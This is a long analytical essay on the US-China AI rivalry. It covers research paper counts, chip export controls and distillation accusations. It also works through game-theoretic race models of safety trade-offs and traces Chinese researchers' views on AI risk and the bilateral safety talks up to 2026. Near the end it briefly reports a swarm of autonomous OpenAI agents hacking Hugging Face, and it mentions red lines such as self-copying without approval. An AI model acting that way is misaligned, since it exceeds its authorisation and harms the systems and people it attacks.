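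Between those two dates, the White House published its AI reports. CNAS's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) argues that China then followed the American plan. Ding also found that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point. So the report in which the White House warned Americans about Chinese papers may have encouraged China's government to act, perhaps as much as AlphaGo did.

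AlphaGo probably made officials treat AI as more urgent, but it didn't start China's AI planning. It can't have started the rise in research either, because China had passed the United States in deep learning papers three years before the match. Some later accounts claim much more than the evidence supports. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay from about 2020 that draws on a book by Kai-Fu Lee, describes President Xi Jinping reacting personally to the Go defeat and then setting the targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

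### Jeffrey Ding's objection

Ding, then at Oxford, listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among the myths about Chinese AI. He argued that a country's strength in AI depends on four things: chips, data, research and a commercial industry. He estimated China's and America's shares of the world total for each, and combined them into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, and the two scores would have been equal only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other three.

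Ding called the index a first estimate, and it relies on rough proxies for things that are hard to measure. It is mainly useful for showing that research output alone is a poor measure of a country's overall capability. China could match the United States in papers and still have about half its overall capability, because it depended on foreign chips and had fewer experienced researchers. Ding judged Chinese work on algorithms to be high in quality but lacking in fundamental innovation, much as Andrew Ng had a year earlier.

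Ding later extended the argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity changed the balance of power as they spread slowly through whole economies, and that the country that invented most did not necessarily gain most. On this view, counts of papers and patents overstate China's position because they measure invention, while ordinary Chinese companies are slower to adopt new technology.

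The Belfer Center essay draws nearly the opposite conclusion about adoption. It notes that Chinese consumers spent $50 through their phones for every dollar Americans did, and expects China to have the advantage in any decade when applying AI matters more than inventing it. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* also finds that China excels in commercial applications, while the United States excels in chips, top talent and basic research. The disagreement is partly about what counts as adoption. Phone payments and face recognition spread very quickly in China, but Ding is concerned with adoption by factories, hospitals and small firms, and success with consumer apps proves little about that.

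### The record up to late 2026

The number of papers published in the mid-2010s did not predict who would build the best AI. Europe published more than China or the United States, but in late 2026 no European company leads, either overall or in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

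The paper counts were a better guide to the direction of change. They showed China gaining on the United States in research in the mid-2010s, and China went on to become the other main developer of advanced models. Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that experts widely believed China was only a step behind, which is still a fair description nine years later.

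Computing power explains much of why China is still behind. The Belfer Center essay claimed that "brain power matters more than computing power", and noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. Counting supercomputers has the same weakness as counting papers, since a small machine counts as much as a giant one. The list also ranks machines by their performance on scientific calculations rather than on training AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total capacity of the AI systems it could identify, and China 15 percent. Chinese owners may disclose less, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

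American policy has contributed to this gap. In October 2022 the US government stopped exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, but the government had banned the H800 too by the time the model was released. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, another chip with reduced performance, and then allowed it again. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

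These controls make the 2017 forecasts harder to judge, because China might have come closer to parity with unrestricted access to chips. A warning can also fail to come true because people act on it, though there is no good evidence that paper counts led to the chip rules. The controls confirmed the point from the investment debate that governments can restrict physical goods much more easily than methods.

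China has an advantage in electricity. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft had unused chips because it couldn't find enough power, while Chinese companies benefit from subsidised electricity and faster approvals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited energy when he said in November 2025 that China was going to win. He soon revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang had a financial interest in the question, because export controls cost Nvidia sales.

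China has done best in open-weight models. Nolan also cites a report by the American investment firm a16z that found China had overtaken the United States in downloads of open models. Downloads measure popularity rather than capability, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed, so this lead partly reflects different business strategies.

How much Chinese research contributed to narrowing the gap with American models is also in dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing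 models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, China's models are weaker evidence of its research strength than they appear. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese teams have also published original methods, such as the attention gate that won Alibaba's Qwen group a prize at NeurIPS. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for leading.

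| Forecast or judgement | Made in | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China is only a step behind (Mozur and Markoff) | May 2017 | Held |
| An investment law won't stop China (Singer) | June 2017 | Held |
| China catches up by 2020 (the plan, as Schmidt put it) | November 2017 | Held for highly cited papers, failed for leading models |
| China is better by 2025 (the same) | November 2017 | Held for paper counts and open-model downloads, failed for the strongest models |
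| China dominates by 2030 (the same) | November 2017 | Still open |
| The US lead lasts five years, then possibly parity (Schmidt's own) | November 2017 | The lead lasted, but parity in models did not follow |
| The US keeps its lead in advanced chips for a decade (Belfer Center) | About 2020 | Held so far |
| Brain power matters more than computing power (the same) | About 2020 | Failed |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost exactly five years after Schmidt spoke, and no Chinese company had a comparable product on the market. Cady and Etzioni's forecasts were much more accurate than his, if slightly too cautious, but they covered only citations. The Belfer Center essay cited those forecasts as a sign that China was preparing a "generational advantage" in AI, which has not appeared even though the forecasts came true.

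### Why published papers give a country little advantage

Once a method is published, foreign competitors can use it almost as soon as companies in the author's own country can. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Chinese companies built their language models on it. Kaiming He and colleagues published ResNet from Beijing, and American companies used it just as freely.

Suppose researchers in China have 60 useful ideas a year and those in the United States have 40. If everyone publishes everything and reads everything, both countries can use all 100, and China's larger output gives it no advantage. Now suppose American companies start keeping ten of their ideas secret. The United States can still use 100, but China can use only 90. China's lead in published ideas has grown from 20 to 30, even though it now has fewer ideas to use than the United States.

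Since the mid-2010s, the leading American companies have become more secretive, while many Chinese developers publish their methods and release their weights. Publication counts therefore became less informative just as China's lead in them became largest. Secrecy has limits, because employees change jobs and competitors can often work out what is possible from a finished product. But even a few months' delay matters when new models appear several times a year.

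Publishing research has some value to the country that does it. Researchers usually know more than they put in a paper, including which approaches failed, and they can start on the next step before anyone else has read it. Using other people's papers also takes skill. A country with few trained researchers could download every NeurIPS paper and still do little with them.

The paper counts of the mid-2010s were better evidence of how many people in China had deep learning skills than of technological advantage. Thousands of deep learning papers from Chinese universities meant thousands of students who knew how to train a network. Some of them were available when DeepSeek, whose staff had mostly trained in China, began hiring in 2023.

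## What race models say about a second research power

A second country with many skilled AI researchers could make AI more dangerous even if it never takes the lead, because whoever is ahead may take less care over safety to stay there. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a small mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in October 2013, a few months after China passed the United States in deep learning papers. The model is about competing teams rather than countries.

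### The model

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

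A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, the gaps between teams are usually much larger than what a team could gain by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can finish first by being slightly more careless than the others.

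Armstrong and colleagues start with the case in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it the difference, se. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

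se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

with a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's safety level s is 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59.5 percent, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25 to 23.8 percent. Raising its safety to 0.6 would also lower its chance of winning safely, to 24.3 percent, so neither team has a reason to change.

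| Number of teams (μ = 1) | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

The effect of a second power therefore depends on enmity. At e = 0.5 a second team adds no risk, while at e = 1 it raises the risk from zero to one half. A new team also adds less risk if many teams are already racing. At e = 1 the fifth team adds only five percentage points, so if several American companies were already racing, one Chinese company would add little risk. The model may understate this risk, because it gives all teams the same enmity, and an American company might mind losing to a Chinese rival far more than to another American one.

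### Knowing who is ahead

The risk changes if every team can see every capability. If the leader has an advantage of Δ over the second team and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader chose a higher safety than that, the second team would overtake it.

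With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can afford a safety of only 0.4. A lead of 0.5 allows every precaution, and exact parity allows none. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might draw, with μ = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only its own capability | 5/9 | 2/3 |
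| Every team's capability | 5/12 | 2/3 |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, as does a leader that knows its rival is close behind, while a team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation. More information doesn't always increase the danger, though the paper's abstract says it does. At e = 0.5, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

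This seems to count against publishing rankings of countries, especially ones that show two rivals as level. The paper counts of the mid-2010s probably had only a slight effect, because they contained so little information about who could build a powerful system. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

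A misleading ranking could do more harm than an accurate one. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 but both teams believe it is 0.1. At e = 0.5, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The Washington Post's headline that China had "eclipsed" the United States could have had this effect if anyone close to building such a system had believed it.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of information, which is that rivals need some of it to make and check agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

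### When disaster is worse than losing

In the 2013 model, a team at full enmity considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Few governments would agree if the disaster were human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the harm from a disaster at C times the value of a safe win, with no upper limit on C. In its model, two states each choose either to pause, which carries no risk, or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if that state wins.

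Their formulas give the threshold value of C above which a state prefers to pause. The thresholds below assume a winner-take-all contest. "Uncertainty" means uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.1 or 0.2.

| State's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level, uncertainty 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
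| Level, uncertainty 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues write that racing is most tempting near parity. This is right at C = 1.5 and low uncertainty, where level states both race but a state ahead by 0.2 pauses. At C = 3, however, level states will both pause as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If one is ahead, it pauses and the other races, because the state behind still has enough to gain from a gamble. A second power that catches up therefore makes a joint pause easier, though it also makes it harder for the leader to pause alone.

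The thresholds depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers, and nobody can measure C. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper is still useful against the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, because that claim fails whenever C is large enough.

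### Bostrom on openness

Open publication helped researchers in China catch up, so whether it was wise depends partly on what close competition does to safety. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front.

He illustrates the effect with a deliberately simple model in which building an AI takes several separate ideas. Suppose a large group has a 50 percent chance of finding each idea in time and a smaller one has a 25 percent chance. If five ideas are needed and nobody publishes, the large group is 32 times as likely as the smaller one to get all five, but if four are already public, it is only twice as likely.

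Bostrom's main worry about a close contest is that the leader can't pause to make its AI safe without losing its lead. Suppose that making a finished AI safe takes another six months. A developer with a two-year lead has time to do this, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. A developer with a small lead could also fall behind by using safety measures that make its AI slower or less capable.

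Openness also has advantages. Outside researchers can find dangers that a project's own staff would prefer not to see, and a small group is less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. If developers expect to share in a rival's success, they have less reason to hurry. In the race model, openness can reduce both Δ and e, and these reductions have opposite effects on risk.

Bostrom therefore treats different kinds of openness separately. He considers sharing safety techniques clearly good and sharing goals and plans generally good. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race. Openness about science and code is most dangerous near the end of a race and much less harmful early on, since the information would probably have spread anyway before it mattered.

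By this argument, publishing AlexNet and ResNet did little harm, because the methods would have reached every serious developer long before anyone was close to superintelligence. The argument applies less well to skills than to information, since researchers in China who learned from open papers and code still had their skills when the stakes became higher. They might have learned the same things a few years later without open publication, however, so the lasting effect of openness on the race is hard to judge.

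### Does the model fit?

The race model describes a few teams close to finishing a decisive system, while a paper count measures a whole research community. The thousands of people in China who wrote deep learning papers in 2015 did not work as one team, and nobody chose a single level of safety for them. Many worked on subjects such as face recognition, where being first would not have given anyone control of the future.

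China's deep learning research community is only indirectly connected to the teams in the model. Companies that later drew on that community, such as DeepSeek, are much more like those teams. China's rise in the mid-2010s was therefore an early sign that the number of teams, n, would grow, but it was a poor guide to any team's capability, c, which came to depend heavily on chips.

It is also unclear whether the AI race has a finish line. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that it does not, and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. If leads are this short, a team loses little by falling behind and has less reason to take risks.

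*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, takes the opposite view and calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". The record so far supports Arbel and Tokson, but it comes from systems far less capable than the one in the model. Arbel and Tokson concede that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a lasting one, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this.

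### The dispute over race rhetoric

Talk of a race may be harmful even if no race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated two weeks after Eric Schmidt's November 2017 speech. They distinguish the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The model suggests how the narrative could lead to the risks of an actual race. If rhetoric raises two teams' enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from zero to one half, even though their capabilities haven't changed.

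There is good evidence that people use the idea of a race to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

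It is harder to show that the rhetoric made any particular system less safe, because companies competing for customers have reasons to hurry anyway. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

Several recent works also doubt that China is trying to win such a race. Transformer notes that the Chinese government's AI+ plan does not mention AGI and that the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that American efforts to win could provoke it to start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds that the rhetoric goes beyond the facts. These sources are less independent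 of each other than they seem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, Dung is a coauthor of Roussel's paper, and the Transformer article draws on a study that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper on AI and global security describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. In 2025, critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence on similar grounds. They noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's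 national plan.

This reply is right that there is a rivalry, which the American chip controls alone would prove, but it doesn't show that racing is the best response. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, separates the claim that many people are building AI very fast from the claim that going fast is each one's best selfish strategy. Only the second would justify giving up on coordination, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, whether that claim holds depends on how bad a disaster would be. On this question, Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match people's.

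A government's talk of a race can affect the debate in a rival country, even though dropping that talk can't make the rival do the same. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan whose first line announced a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

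## Chinese researchers' views on safety and the record of cooperation

Researchers in China were publicly debating the dangers of advanced AI by 2015, two years before the State Council plan. Some looked forward to machines that would surpass people, and at least one prominent researcher thought nobody should try to build them.

### Attitudes in the mid-2010s

The best-known figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had papers at NIPS and ICML in 2015. Of those contacted, 352 replied, or 21 percent. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asian respondents gave this an even chance of happening within about 30 years, and North Americans within 74 years. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse 2019), a set of conference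 slides, shows a median of 28 years for China.

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree rather than where they worked. More than half of the NeurIPS authors from China in 2018 worked at American institutions, and many of the survey's Chinese respondents were probably living in the United States too. The figures are therefore weak evidence about opinion in Chinese laboratories.

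The wording of the question affected the estimates more than the respondents' region did. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the overall estimate rose by 77 years, from 45 to 122. The gap between Asia and North America was 44 years. The regional figures also don't show who was more worried, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may be looking forward to it.

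Baidu's leaders took part in the same debate. In March 2015 Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Later that month Robin Li, the head of Baidu, put the comparison to Elon Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. Musk called it a bad analogy and said AI was more like nuclear energy, which is easier to release than to contain. Gates largely agreed and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

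Ng was born in Britain and worked in California, so his remark is poor evidence of what researchers in China thought. Li relayed Ng's view while asking questions, which didn't commit him to it. Tse's slides include a later set of principles from Li, the first of which makes safety and control the highest principle for AI. Li may have changed his mind, or his company may have been responding to government attention.

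Huang Tiejun of Peking University had thought about the subject in more detail. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his 2015 essay on a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one. He expected engineers to copy the brain's functions and thought electronic devices were better than biological ones. He also thought machines could learn from growing stores of data, run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

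Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and would let humanity escape its physical limits. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, one of China's foremost machine learning researchers, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. He argued that strong AI, meaning machines with minds comparable to ours, would probably be the greatest survival crisis humanity had faced, and that serious researchers who believed they might succeed in building it should therefore not try. Zhou also thought that mainstream AI research wasn't heading towards strong AI, so most of his colleagues could have followed his advice without changing their work. Tencent would have had to change more, because a vice president quoted by Tse named AGI as one of the three strategic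 directions of the company's AI laboratory.

### How far to trust a few public voices

Tse's slides quote three Chinese thinkers on threats to human survival: Zhou, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These quotations don't show how common such fears were among Chinese researchers. NIPS had 104 authors in China in 2016, and if only 3 percent of them had shared Zhou's fears, that would still have been about three people, as many as Tse quotes. He could have used the same quotations if 60 percent had shared them. Tse was also making a case for cooperation, so he had reason to choose people who were worried.

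Political limits on speech make Chinese statements harder to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent people may avoid contradicting the Communist Party or may repeat a message on request, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled its view. Most of the statements are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences, so the post rejects the idea that they are meant to fool foreigners. That argument is convincing, but it doesn't rule out other motives, such as wanting to look like a farsighted member of a global elite, which the post also considers plausible in some cases.

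How people spend the money they control is a better test. Huang went on to lead the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and has called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development. Yet BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the same post. Zhou Bowen, who leads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took up safety later and argues that it should advance at the same rate as capability. His laboratory has one of China's largest and best safety groups, whose work includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

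Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, worried more about existing systems. In 2022 he said that people had lost control of neural networks while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him an incentive to emphasise the problem.

### Safety research by country

Papers are less selective evidence than speeches. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimated that about 1 percent of Chinese AI papers and 5 percent of American ones from 2017–2021 were about safety. Its latest data, for 2019–2024, include 6,772 safety papers with Chinese authors and 11,829 with American authors. These make up 1.5 percent of all Chinese AI papers and 4.5 percent of all American ones from those years.

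These averages cover a period of very fast growth in China. Its annual number of safety papers rose by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, while America's rose by 66 percent. If both grew steadily, China went from about 460 papers a year to 2,100, and the United States from 1,500 to 2,500. Safety's share of all AI papers would then have doubled in China, from about 1 percent to 2 percent, and risen in the United States from about 4 percent to 5 percent. By these estimates, China had nearly caught up in the number of safety papers by 2024, but its researchers still devoted a much smaller share of their work to safety.

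The quality gap is small by one measure. Nearly 14 percent of each country's safety papers were among the most-cited tenth for their year. Tsinghua University had 145 of these papers, more than any other institution, and Carnegie Mellon was next with 126. But Carnegie Mellon's averaged more than twice as many citations, and home bias in citations, which helps Chinese papers in general, may have helped Tsinghua.

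ETO defines safety research very broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists clusters of work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable models and gender bias. Most of these papers have little to do with the kind of catastrophe Zhou Zhihua feared, so the counts can't show which country does more to prevent one. Like ETO's other counts, they leave out papers with no English title or abstract, and the classifier that picks the safety papers sometimes makes mistakes.

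The American share also differs greatly between ETO's three releases:

| Period covered | Safety papers worldwide | American share | Chinese share | American share of most-cited | Chinese share of most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Faster growth elsewhere explains part of the fall from 40 to 21 percent. India's annual output, for example, rose by 1,481 percent between 2019 and 2024, from a very low base. But the American total in ETO's data also fell, which growth elsewhere can't explain. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018–2023, the American share works out to about 13,500 papers. The next release, which drops 2018 and adds 2024, has only 11,829. American output was larger in 2024 than in 2019, so the total should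 have risen. ETO must have changed its data or its classification of papers between the two releases.

Missing affiliations are a likely cause. ETO divides each country's papers by all safety papers, including those with no recorded author affiliation. In the latest release, the ten leading countries' shares add up to only 57 percent. If more affiliations were missing than before, every country's share would fall, and China's may have stayed at 12 percent because its rapid growth offset the drop.

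The ratio between the two countries is more reliable than either country's share if the missing records affect both about equally. Measured by that ratio, the American lead shrank from 3.3 to 1 in the first release to 1.75 to 1 in the latest.

### Meetings and proposals before 2020

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, held the two meetings that did most to draw leading researchers' attention to AI safety, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The first produced an open letter and the second a list of 23 principles. Both became known in China. Huang Tiejun responded to the letter by predicting that machines would match people within 15 to 30 years, and Tse said in a 2019 talk that the Asilomar principles and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had meaningfully influenced Chinese thinkers.

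Companies had their own forum, the Partnership on AI, which several large American technology companies founded in 2016. Baidu became its first Chinese member in 2018 and named the safety and reliability of AI systems as a major reason for joining. Baidu left in 2020, citing the cost, as relations between the United States and China were getting worse. Membership fees are small for a company of Baidu's size, so cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

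Brian Tse made the most detailed proposals in this period for cooperation between China and the West. He was then a policy affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later founded the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. He divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and racing.

To reduce accidents, Tse proposed that Chinese and foreign researchers attend the same safety workshops, test their systems on shared benchmarks and write technical standards together. To limit misuse, he wanted laboratories to agree on when to withhold research. OpenAI had just held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and he pointed out that this would achieve little if people elsewhere could get the same technology. He took some encouragement from a Google Brain contest on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a program misidentify them. A Tsinghua team won both the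 attack and defence events.

Tse's most ambitious idea was for other leading laboratories to adopt a policy from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the race model, a laboratory that sincerely makes this promise has very low enmity. But a rival has to believe the promise, and each laboratory would decide for itself whether another project deserved its help. An American company in 2019 could easily have found reasons to say that a Chinese project did not.

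Tse's slides also list seven research partnerships that companies had formed with universities or other companies, most of them linking China with another country. MIT had two of these, with the Chinese companies SenseTime and iFlytek. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to both companies over their alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and MIT ended its agreement with iFlytek the following year. Joint work on safety depended on institutions that had reasons unrelated to safety to break off contact, even though it had seemed the uncontroversial part of AI research.

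### From open letters to a national network

Cooperation picked up again in 2023, after ChatGPT made the risks easier to imagine. In May, leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October, Chinese and Western scientists met in Britain for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a letter calling for coordinated action on safety research and governance. One of the main conveners of the dialogues is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

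Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park and invited China despite considerable criticism. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models might cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the summit, government bodies that would test advanced models.

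China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. Some accounts date it to June 2025, which is when Singer, Elmgren and Guest published their study of it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Yao, Zeng Yi and the policy scholar Xue Lan are among the people behind it.

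The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't seem set up to test models, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues find the quality of some of these tests unclear. They think the government supported the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association's leaders may well be more worried about catastrophe than the officials who approved it.

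Singer and colleagues trace China's AI safety policy back to individual scientists. A few Chinese experts worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. International statements and summits then gave them standing at home, and in July 2024 the party leadership adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety. The timing fits both this account and a simpler one, in which the models improved so much that officials in every large country began to pay attention.

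### Official talks in 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to launch new talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea but didn't formalise it.

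Cooperation became more pressing in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, an accusation China called groundless.

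China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The officials in charge were therefore mainly responsible for economic and trade policy. They had the authority to reach an agreement quickly, but the next tariff dispute could also disrupt the AI talks because they were part of the trade consultations.

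Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Superintelligence usually means something far beyond present systems, so a channel for "SI incidents" could in principle cover very little if the term is read that way, or almost everything if it is read as another name for AI.

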